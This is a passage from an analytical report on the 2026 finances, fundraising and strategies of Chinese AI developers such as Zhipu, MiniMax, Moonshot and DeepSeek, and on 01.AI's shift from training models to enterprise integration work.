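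### What Zhipu and MiniMax spend and earn

Zhipu listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax on 9 January. Zhipu, then officially called Knowledge Atlas Technology, raised about HK$5 billion ($640 million). MiniMax sought up to about $530 million. Both companies now have to publish accounts, which are the best evidence of what it costs a start-up to keep building models.

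| First half of the year | Zhipu, 2025 | Zhipu, 2026 | MiniMax, 2025 | MiniMax, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191m yuan | 954m yuan | $30m | $117m |
| Gross profit | 95m yuan | 252m yuan | $4m | $21m |
| Research and development | 1,595m yuan | 2,131m yuan | $124m | $297m |
| Adjusted loss | 1,752m yuan | 1,964m yuan | $139m | $293m |
| Adjusted loss ÷ revenue | 9.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

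The figures come from Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The adjusted loss leaves out share-based pay and some accounting effects, which can be huge. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a loss before tax of $1.87 billion on revenue of $79 million, but the company probably didn't spend most of that, because before a listing the accounts treat investors' preferred shares as a debt that grows as the company becomes more valuable.

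In January 2025 Lee said that a start-up losing five, ten or twenty times its revenue could not justify its spending on chips. In the six months after R1 came out, Zhipu lost nine times its revenue and MiniMax almost five times, but both still sold shares to investors in January 2026.

If anything, Lee's estimate of $200 million to $300 million a year for chips was low. Zhipu and MiniMax are each spending about $600 million a year on research and development, though that figure includes salaries. MiniMax attributes its increased spending mainly to renting computing power for training.

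A single training run accounts for very little of Zhipu's research and development spending. GLM-5.3-Flash, which Zhipu released in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, uses 18 billion of them for each token and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens. Pre-training it took about 3.2 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of thumb, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3. At V3's training speed and GPU rental price, the final run would have cost about $5 million. Zhipu spent about $317 million on research and development in the first half of 2026, about 60 times as much.

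Some of Zhipu's recent progress came after pre-training. GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and number of parameters as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Zhipu spent a month giving it more reinforcement learning on long tasks, and reports that the model's completion rate on the company's own programming test rose by more than 50%. A company like 01.AI could train somebody else's open-weight model in the same way. But Zhipu believes pre-training sets the upper limit on a model's ability, and is already training a new base model.

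### Higher prices for models that are free to download

Unlike the customers in Lee's argument, Zhipu's have kept paying for access to its models even though the parameters of both its models and DeepSeek's are free. Between the start of 2026 and late August, Zhipu's average price for access doubled while usage rose more than fortyfold.

In July, GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million output tokens and DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.87, according to Gordon (2026), in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*. A shortage of computing power probably helped Zhipu raise its prices. Knowledge Atlas Technology wrote in its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* that demand had exceeded supply since February. Still, many buyers paid five times DeepSeek's price, presumably because they thought the model was better.

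So far the extra money pays for only a small part of the models' development. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct costs of serving customers, such as the computing power to run the models. In the first half of 2026, it covered 12% of research and development spending at Zhipu and 7% at MiniMax. If margins and research spending stayed the same, Zhipu would need 8.5 times its present revenue to cover its research, and MiniMax about 14 times. Zhipu's revenue grew fivefold in a year, so this is conceivable, but research spending is also growing, by 34% at Zhipu and 139% at MiniMax.

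A lead over other Chinese models also tends to be short. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, and Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in mid-July. Zhipu's shares fell 40% in the two days after K3 appeared.

Before that fall, Zhipu's market value had at times passed HK$1 trillion ($128 billion), although its 2025 revenue was about $106 million. At that valuation, it could have funded two years of research by selling new shares worth 1% of the company. Selling shares at such prices lets a company keep losing twice its revenue for as long as investors stay enthusiastic.

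Zhipu may need them again soon. It had 4 billion yuan in cash at the end of June, enough to cover about a year of adjusted losses, while MiniMax had enough for more than two years. Zhipu's directors had already proposed a second listing, on Shanghai's technology board, in *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (Knowledge Atlas Technology, 2026). Later in June the Shanghai exchange set out how AI companies without much revenue could list there, according to *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US* (Shen, 2026).

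### Moonshot's K3

Lee's general claim is hardest to reconcile with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot introduced the model on 16 July 2026, four days before Bloomberg published Lee's remarks, and was showing it at the Shanghai conference where he made them. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model released up to then.

Moonshot said K3 performed close to Anthropic's Fable 5, perhaps the best model then available to the public. The independent ranking site Arena.AI put K3 first. Gordon (2026) reports in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that many observers, including Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close for at least another six months. American companies have since released stronger models.

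K3's output costs $15 per million tokens, which is 17 times the price of DeepSeek-V4-Pro but well below Fable 5's $50, so Moonshot is selling K3 as a cheaper alternative to the best American models. Moonshot already had American customers. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, built its Composer 2 model on an earlier Kimi model, and the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for its simpler coding work.

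In June Moonshot was seeking investment at a valuation of $30 billion, six times its valuation half a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026). After K3 it raised $3.5 billion, more than the $1 billion to $2 billion it had first hoped for. *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) reports that this round valued the company at $35 billion (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). By October its valuation had reached about $50 billion.

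Moonshot is private and doesn't publish accounts as Zhipu does, so outsiders can't tell whether K3 will pay for itself. Dina (2026) observed in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* that investors were bidding for the company even though open-weight AI loses money.

### StepFun's phones and cars

StepFun, founded in 2023 by former Microsoft vice president Jiang Daxin, has looked for customers who can't easily switch to another model. It builds its models into phones and cars. 郭添 reports that the models run on more than 42 million devices, and argues that a company selling only online access will lose developers to whoever is cheapest. A carmaker that has designed a dashboard around one model has more reason to keep it.

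StepFun had revenue of nearly 500 million yuan (about $70 million) in 2025 and expected about 1.2 billion yuan in 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026). It raised more than 20 billion yuan in the first five months of 2026, more than forty times its 2025 revenue. Its investors include the Chinese internet company Tencent and makers of phones and phone parts. In June it was preparing to apply for a Hong Kong listing at a valuation of up to $12 billion.

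StepFun's plan partly fits Lee's advice, since he also thinks a start-up needs a business that doesn't depend on having the best model. But StepFun has not concluded that it should stop building models.

### DeepSeek takes outside money

DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in June 2026 at a $52 billion valuation, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek weighs IPO as Zhipu embraces AGI* (2026). The terms were unusually good for DeepSeek. Tencent, the retailer JD.com and the battery maker CATL agreed to take no voting rights and not to sell their shares for five years, according to Gordon's *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (2026). A state investment fund received voting rights and may sell at any time.

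It is less clear why DeepSeek wanted the money, since Liang's hedge fund could have paid for years of research. Some reports suggest that DeepSeek needed a market value for its shares because rivals were luring away its researchers with stock. That may explain the June round, but it hardly explains the further 80 billion to 100 billion yuan that DeepSeek was seeking in October, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO after $50 billion valuation* (2026). Costs had probably grown beyond what Liang could or wanted to pay.

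| Date (2026) | Company | Money raised or sought | Company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Zhipu | HK$5.0bn ($640m), Hong Kong listing | – |
| 9 January | MiniMax | up to about $530m sought, Hong Kong listing | – |
| January | StepFun | over 5bn yuan (about $730m) | – |
| May | StepFun | nearly $2.5bn | up to $12bn (June) |
| June | DeepSeek | $7.4bn, including almost $3bn from Liang | $52bn |
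| July | Moonshot | $3.5bn | $35bn |
| October | Moonshot | amount not reported | about $50bn |
| October | DeepSeek | 80bn to 100bn yuan sought ($12bn to $15bn) | – |

Lee was wrong that nobody would fund frontier models. These companies raised more than $14 billion between January and July, not counting MiniMax's listing or the October rounds.

### A model built for $20 million

Arcee AI, an American start-up with about 30 employees, trained its own model on a much smaller budget. In January 2026 it released Trinity Large, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are used for each token. Arcee pre-trained it on 17 trillion tokens, using 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips for 33 days. The company put the total cost at $20 million, including salaries and data.

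Trinity Large was more than a year behind the frontier, although Arcee spent $20 million on it, more than 01.AI's entire revenue in 2024. The first version, which was only lightly fine-tuned, scored 63.3 on the science test GPQA. That was between DeepSeek-V3 (59.1) and R1 (71.5), which anyone had been able to download for about a year.

Arcee may still have had a good reason to build it. Some American companies are wary of Chinese models, and Gordon reports that Congress is investigating Airbnb and Cursor for using them. An American company that wants a domestic open-weight model has fewer to choose from. 01.AI had no such advantage in China, where the best free models were Chinese too.

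### Distillation

Distillation may be a cheaper way to keep up. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to teach smaller models. If each were 5,000 tokens long, buying the same number from Fable 5 at $50 per million tokens would cost about $200,000, which is what Zhipu spends on research roughly every three hours.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that during talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

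People disagree about how much distillation helped. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view seems more likely, because a model that learns only from another model's answers would have trouble coming as close to the best as K3 did. But all of these people have a stake in the answer, and the companies don't publish enough about their training data to settle the question.

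Even if the official is right, distillation would not explain why Moonshot and the others pre-train. A company can distil an American model into DeepSeek's open-weight model as easily as into its own, and save the cost of pre-training. This is one point in favour of Lee's choice. But distillation also weakens his claim about unlimited resources, because a developer that can copy some of the leaders' progress doesn't have to match their spending.

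A White House official also accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia processors. If it did, K3 is weaker evidence that a Chinese company can reach the frontier with the chips it is allowed to buy.

### How far ahead the Americans are

In July 2026 Lee estimated that the American lead had widened to 15 months, from three months in March 2025. If both estimates are right, the billions of dollars that Chinese start-ups raised in the meantime were not enough for them to keep up.

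Lee's estimate is hard to reconcile with K3. Fifteen months before July 2026 was April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, but K3 was competing with Fable 5, a much stronger model. Lee may have been thinking of models that American companies had not yet released, or of an industry average, in which case a single good Chinese model would matter less. His November range of six to twelve months for open-weight models fits the evidence better.

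The gap between Chinese and American models also looks smaller just after a Chinese release and larger after the next American one. Zhipu's score on a widely used index of model ability from the research firm Artificial Analysis rose from 32 to 60 in about eleven months. That is fast, but whether Zhipu was catching up depends on how fast the American models were improving over the same period.

### Survivors, and the money that kept them going

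Lee's forecast of three survivors has so far been wrong. If anything, the number of serious Chinese AI developers has grown. In mid-July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among many companies' models, came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu. Only DeepSeek was on Lee's list. OpenRouter's ranking probably understates usage of the other two, Alibaba and ByteDance, because they have their own cloud services. Even Meituan, a food delivery company, has trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

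Lee could reply that he was describing where the market would end up, and that the losses at Zhipu and MiniMax can't last. He could add that the survivors support his claim, since they needed sums that very few companies can raise. This reply has some merit, because no start-up in this group has shown that it can pay for frontier research from what it earns.

But the survivors did not have nearly unlimited resources when they decided to continue. MiniMax's revenue in 2024 was $30.5 million, only about twice 01.AI's. Zhipu ended that year with 2.3 billion yuan in cash, less than its adjusted loss for the year. Even in July 2026, the AI analyst Grace Shao described Chinese labs to Gordon as "compute-constrained, capital-constrained, and talent-constrained". Most of the money came after the survivors had kept releasing better models, so it cannot be the reason they could afford to continue.

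Investors were gloomy in January 2025, and Lee couldn't have known how generous they would become. Stopping was a reasonable decision for a company in 01.AI's position. His later claim that hardly anyone else could justify continuing is much harder to defend, unless "justify" means the models must already pay for themselves.

Investors may become less willing to fund these companies. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in American technology shares, fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, and Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. Moonshot hopes to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*), and DeepSeek could list in Shanghai as early as the second quarter.

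## July to December 2026: how observers judged the concession, and how 01.AI has fared

01.AI spent the second half of 2026 preparing to list in Hong Kong as a company that no longer builds models from scratch, while its old rivals raised billions to train them. Its revenue in 2025 was about 250 million yuan ($35 million), roughly two and a half times the 2024 figure. That number comes from Lee, as do most of the others, and much of the praise for 01.AI in the Chinese press is close to advertising.

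### What 01.AI sells

01.AI fine-tunes a model from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu, installs it on the customer's machines and connects it to the customer's data. Lee told 宋 that without that connection, the model is like a very clever new graduate who doesn't know how the company works.

The connection relies on an ontology, a map of the things a business deals with and how they relate.

Suppose the head of a furniture maker asks why a big customer's delivery is late. The order is in the sales system, the stock count in the warehouse system, and the supplier's delivery dates in the purchasing system. Each system may use a different code for the same table leg. The ontology records that these codes refer to one part and links that part to the order and the order to the customer. The software can then trace the delay to the missing part and pass the relevant records to the model. The ontology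 can also record who may approve a rush order, so that the software requests approval from the right person before placing one.

Much of this knowledge has never been written down, so 01.AI sends engineers to work at the customer's offices. They watch how the staff do their jobs, identify the rules, and turn them into instructions that software can follow.

In July 2026, 01.AI launched a platform called Wance in Chinese and TrueNorth in English, with separate products for chief executives, sales staff and investment managers. Lee uses the chief executive's version, Boss AI, every day. An assistant he built for himself reads meeting records, picks out key employees and warns him about who might resign.

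He told 宋 that 01.AI avoids small jobs, such as a customer service program for a few hundred thousand yuan, because they lose money and barely change the customer's business. He wants contracts worth tens of millions of yuan, which often begin with consulting at lower fees than McKinsey's.

### "The Palantir of China"

Lee calls 01.AI "the Palantir of China", after an American company that first combined data for the military and intelligence agencies, and later for businesses. In *一个AI时代的旧神，换个马甲就能赚钱？*, republished by Huxiu, the columnist 二毛 (2026) gives Airbus as the standard example of Palantir's work for businesses. To build more of its A350 airliners, Airbus had to coordinate hundreds of teams in four countries and about five million parts. Palantir brought the data on production schedules, deliveries and defects together on one platform, and A350 deliveries sped up by 33%.

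01.AI's best-known foreign customer is Kazakhstan. Before founding the company, Lee advised several governments and found that they all wanted sovereign AI, meaning AI that no foreign supplier could control. He now sits on Kazakhstan's AI development council. 01.AI has worked on AlemLLM, a Kazakh-language model, and on a national AI teaching platform, according to 智东西's *融资数亿元，零一万物要搬去DeepSeek大本营了* (2026). It has also set up a joint venture there, Q.AI, led by a former vice-minister for AI. A pilot of AI-supported lessons in rural schools is due to expand to 500 schools.

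In Kazakhstan, 01.AI resembles Palantir mostly in how it finds work, by winning over the people at the top. The language model and teaching platform there have little in common with what Palantir did for Airbus. 01.AI's joint venture with the Thai conglomerate Charoen Pokphand is closer, since it uses AI to improve the results of chicken farms. Neither the Kazakhstan work nor the joint venture has a published result to compare with the 33% at Airbus.

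The main result 01.AI cites comes from its own use of its software. 贝隆 reports a claim by 01.AI's product chief that after the company began using it, orders rose about fivefold and twice as many sales leads became contracts. But 01.AI had also started pursuing much larger contracts, which would have raised the value of its orders with or without the software.

### Orders, revenue and profit

| Measure | Figure | What is uncertain |
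|---|---|---|
| Orders signed in 2025 | about 500 million yuan | How much of this will become revenue |
| Revenue in 2025 | 250 million yuan | Lee says it is audited, but the accounts are not public |
| Orders in 2026 | more than 1.5 billion yuan by May | Some later reports call this a target for the whole year |
| Yearly costs | reportedly just over 200 million yuan | Which costs this includes |
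| Staff | about 240 | How many of them work on customers' projects |
| Business outside China | about half | Whether this means half of revenue or half of orders |

An order is a promise to buy. It becomes revenue only as 01.AI does the work, and cash only when the customer pays. If a mining company signs a three-year contract for 30 million yuan, 01.AI can report the full 30 million as an order at once but might record only 10 million as revenue in the first year. The customer could also cut the project short, or accept the work and pay two years late. In 2025, 01.AI's revenue was half the value of its new orders, which is normal for a company whose orders are growing fast and doesn't mean customers cancelled the other half.

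Sources differ on whether the 1.5 billion yuan ($220 million) is the value of orders 01.AI has already won or its target for 2026. 宋 wrote in June that the company's contracts for 2026 had already reached that amount, but in the same interview asked Lee about an order "target" of 1.5 billion. 贝隆 and 二毛 both say orders had passed it by May. Yet at the end of October, 每日经济新闻's *零一万物获杭州国资数亿元投资 总部将落地杭州* (2026) and 科创板日报's *杭州国资入股李开复创办的零一万物* (2026) again described it as a target for 2026.

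The October reports may have repeated an old target. Lee's statement in July that orders were running at three to four times the previous year's level fits the higher claim. But if 01.AI signed 1.5 billion yuan of contracts in five months, it is odd that it didn't announce a larger total when it had new investors to announce.

Even if all the contracts are firm, 01.AI still has to carry them out. In 2025 it earned about 1 million yuan of revenue per employee, going by its present staff of 240. To turn 1.5 billion yuan of orders into revenue within a year, it would need more than 6 million per employee. It could get closer to that if the contracts include a lot of computer hardware, which brings in revenue with little work but usually has a lower profit margin than software.

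If the reported cost of just over 200 million yuan a year were 01.AI's total spending, the company would have made a profit on its 2025 revenue of 250 million, and Lee would surely have mentioned it. According to 二毛, he was only hoping to break even in 2026. The cost figure therefore probably leaves out hardware and outside contractors for particular projects, or refers to a later period, after 01.AI had cut its spending.

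By July, Lee's aim was to make a profit in a single quarter of 2027. That is much easier than making a profit over a whole year, because salaries are spread evenly across the year while revenue from big projects is not. For example, a company with costs of 60 million yuan a quarter and quarterly revenue of 30 million, 30 million, 40 million and 120 million would make 60 million in the last quarter but lose 20 million over the year. One profitable quarter would help 01.AI sell its shares, but wouldn't show that the business can support itself.

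It is also unclear what Lee meant by half. Semafor and The Next Web write that half of 01.AI's "business" comes from abroad, while 信報 and TechNode write that half of its revenue does. If he meant revenue, foreign customers would have brought in about 125 million yuan at the 2025 level. Two of the large contracts Lee names are in the Chinese cities of Wuhan and Neijiang. The Neijiang contract is worth more than 150 million yuan, and Lee described both as examples of local governments carrying out the national policy of spreading AI through the economy. A good part of domestic demand therefore depends on public money.

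### Praise, and who it came from

Foreign coverage of Lee's July statement was friendly and brief. Semafor wrote that his approach "has paid off", citing the share of foreign clients. This is weak evidence, because half of a small business is still small, and the foreign share would also rise if sales in China fell. The Next Web called 01.AI's story "a strategic retreat that turned into a business", which is a fairer summary because it implies only that the business exists. The article left open whether investors would reward or punish Lee's "humility".

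Chinese coverage was warmer, but less independent. 贝隆, writing for the financial site Gelonghui, insisted that 01.AI had shown foresight and had not fallen behind. Another Gelonghui article, 金融界's *杭州国资数亿元入局，李开复的零一万物加速冲刺IPO* (2026), argued that investors now care less about how good a company's model is than about whether businesses keep paying for it. It cited Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, most of it from businesses. That revenue shows that businesses will pay for AI, but Anthropic sells access to models it trains itself, so its success is at least as good an argument for building models as for giving them up.

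The consultancy Frost & Sullivan put TrueNorth on its 2026 list of ten AI agents with commercial potential. Frost & Sullivan is also 01.AI's partner in training the engineers who work at customers' offices, so the listing is not neutral either.

Opinion was already divided before the July interview. In the essay *AI教父也反思?*, datayuan reports that some people thought 01.AI had sunk from innovating to integrating other companies' technology, while others saw a pragmatic commercial choice. datayuan mostly agreed with the second group and concluded that 01.AI had found a way to survive that suited it better.

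二毛 was much harsher. He recalled Lee once saying that 01.AI was protected from competitors by its ability to do everything itself, from training models to making applications. The company then handed most of its model-training staff to Alibaba before the applications had succeeded. 二毛 compared it to a bun shop that no longer mixes its own filling but still expects a place among the great bun makers. Lee said a third of the desks were empty after the transfer. Morale was so low that he asked the remaining staff to look at him and smile when they passed him in the corridor.

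In 二毛's view, Lee has a talent for finding a bigger story when the old one stops working. He had done it before at Sinovation Ventures, which began by giving start-ups offices and advice and later presented itself as an investment firm with special knowledge of AI. The criticism is a little unfair, because Sinovation's change worked. The firm raised $15 million when it opened in 2009 and was managing about 15 billion yuan by 2019.

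Named analysts, investors and former employees have otherwise said little in public about whether Lee was right, and the one insider datayuan quotes is anonymous. They have probably said little because 01.AI is now too small to attract much attention beside its old rivals, which are worth tens of billions of dollars, but their silence might instead mean that they agree with him.

### Slow, customised work

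二毛's main worry is that 01.AI will repeat the history of SenseTime and CloudWalk, Chinese image recognition companies of the previous decade. They too had good technology and large customers, but each contract turned into a long job of adapting the software, fitting it into the customer's systems, getting the customer to accept it and then waiting for the money. In 2024, SenseTime lost 4.3 billion yuan on revenue of 3.8 billion, and CloudWalk lost 696 million yuan on revenue of 398 million. A year later, customers owed SenseTime more than 3.3 billion yuan in bills over three years old.

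Lee answered the charge of slowness at a Peking University event on 7 August. According to 金融界's *零一万物拟2027赴港IPO，李开复明确表态，满足条件就上市不追高估值* (2026), a summary the site labels as AI-generated, he conceded that the business could not grow as explosively as consumer apps or sales of access to models, but said that business customers stay longer and that he wasn't chasing a high valuation. In July, he had told Bloomberg Television, "We are not a token factory", and said that nobody should expect fiftyfold growth.

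Lee's bolder answer to 宋 was that AI has made customised software cheap, because a team can now go from a demonstration to a usable product in a day, a week or a couple of months. If that is right, the old companies' problem has partly gone away. But cheap programming doesn't make customers approve the work or pay their bills any sooner, and much of SenseTime's trouble was unpaid bills. It also doesn't remove the need to send people to customers. Lee said that 01.AI has more demand than it can handle and is held back by a shortage of staff who speak English, Arabic and other languages and can travel to customers.

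Lee also told 宋 that selling software to Chinese businesses would not become really attractive until chief executives took charge of AI themselves and companies paid for results instead of choosing the cheapest bid. The benefits would also have to be larger and measurable, and trials much cheaper. 宋 noted that not all of this had happened yet.

### A company that sells through one man

Lee is 01.AI's chief salesman. He met more than a hundred chief executives one-to-one in a year, half of them outside China, and once arranged to see 30 in two days in Switzerland. He told 宋 that 10% to 15% of such approaches end in a contract.

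A hundred meetings would produce roughly 10 to 15 contracts. If those contracts accounted for the whole 1.5 billion yuan, they would average about 100 million to 150 million yuan each, close to the size of the Neijiang contract. Lee usually speaks of contracts in the tens of millions, so either his colleagues bring in a good deal of business without him, which would be encouraging, or a few very large customers make up most of the total.

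二毛 thinks customers are buying Lee's reputation. He compares 01.AI to a consulting firm with one star partner, whose clients would follow him if he left. Lee is 65, and datayuan quotes him as saying that he spends only a third of his time on 01.AI and the rest on Sinovation and on international events and speeches. The anonymous insider called him more of a figurehead than a day-to-day decision-maker. That description suggests the company could run without him, but if 二毛 is right about the customers, it would soon lose business.

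Lee's best answer is the product range he launched in July. He says farms and mines have little in common, but their chief executives all have to judge risks, keep good people and make sure staff carry out their plans. One product could therefore serve them all, and someone other than Lee could sell it. He says management tools already win contracts more often than pure consulting, because customers find them easier to understand. But 01.AI hasn't published how its revenue splits between products and custom work, so outsiders can't tell how far it has moved towards products.

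### Models from other companies

Lee responds to concerns about relying on other companies' models by saying that customers like having a choice. *李开复的AI新战场，为何是杭州？* (张, 2026) reports that he calls this "model freedom". He says a business can control its AI without training a model if it can choose its technology, keep its data and know-how, and avoid depending on a single supplier.

This is a good argument for the customer, but it helps 01.AI less. Any other software company can download the same models and offer the same freedom, and a customer that can change its model can also more easily change the firm that installs it. 01.AI's main protection is that a customer won't want to pay twice for building the ontology. That gives 01.AI a reason to accept the slow, customised projects that critics like 二毛 dislike most.

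Lee expects money to move towards companies like his. He told 张 that in three years, Silicon Valley's AI application companies would probably be worth more in total than the companies that build the models. The two groups may be hard to tell apart by then. Anthropic and OpenAI already sell programming tools and other software built on their own models, and they could do more of the work 01.AI does. Even if Lee is right about the industry, a small integrator may not benefit.

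### The platform closes and Hangzhou invests

On 10 August 2026, 01.AI announced that it would close its public model platform, where developers could try its models and pay to use them in their own software. 凤凰网科技 reported that new registrations and payments stopped that day. Trials and software access ended on 3 September, and customers had until 3 December to claim back unused credit. The company now earns money from projects for businesses and governments.

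On 28 October, 01.AI signed an agreement with the city of Hangzhou and its Linping district, whose state-owned funds are together investing several hundred million yuan. 金融界 admits that the sum is not very large. It is still large for 01.AI, probably more than the company's 2025 revenue. In return, 01.AI is moving its headquarters to Linping, a manufacturing area not well known for AI.

Lee told 张 that Hangzhou was the only city to produce a complete plan within a month, and that 01.AI needed a city that understood and supported it if it was to list the following year. Linping has plenty of factories that could become customers. It also offers companies up to 2 million yuan a year each in vouchers for computing power, according to 涂, 刘 and 胡 (2026), in *“牵手”零一万物总部项目 临平走出AI产业融合新路径*. The district and 01.AI will set up a fund to invest in local companies.

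The local press seems unsure what sort of company Hangzhou has attracted. 张 calls the headquarters a flagship project for general-purpose models, the city's next after DeepSeek and Qwen, but explains in the same article that 01.AI has stopped competing to build them. 涂 and colleagues write that Linping will use 01.AI as its "core large model" to attract suppliers and partners. If district officials expect a model builder, they may be disappointed. Or they may just like the prestige of the old label, which 01.AI has good reason not to correct before a share sale.

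The money from Hangzhou is probably only part of the funding round that Lee mentioned in July. He said that 01.AI was raising money before its listing, and that the round would close around when it published its first annual results. Its financial year ends in December, so the round could close in early 2027 at the soonest. 信報 reported that he gave neither the target amount nor the names of likely investors.

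01.AI also has to dismantle the offshore holding structure through which investors own it, as Moonshot did in May. Lee told Bloomberg Television that the company's figures were ready and the rest was a matter of procedure, but he also said it had a lot of work to do before it could apply. He plans to spend the proceeds on research and the costly computing infrastructure behind its services. The company saved money by giving up training, but its new business evidently needs a lot of capital too.

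In an interview published in September, Lee said that highly valued AI companies still had to show how they would make a profit, according to 东方财富网's *创新工场李开复：中国AI企业迎来出海最好时刻* (2026). Investors will ask 01.AI the same thing. 二毛 says they should check its accounts for how much revenue recurs each year, how much comes from products, how much work 01.AI can reuse across customers, and how many customers buy again. On 8 November, 张 reported that the company was still aiming to list in 2027.
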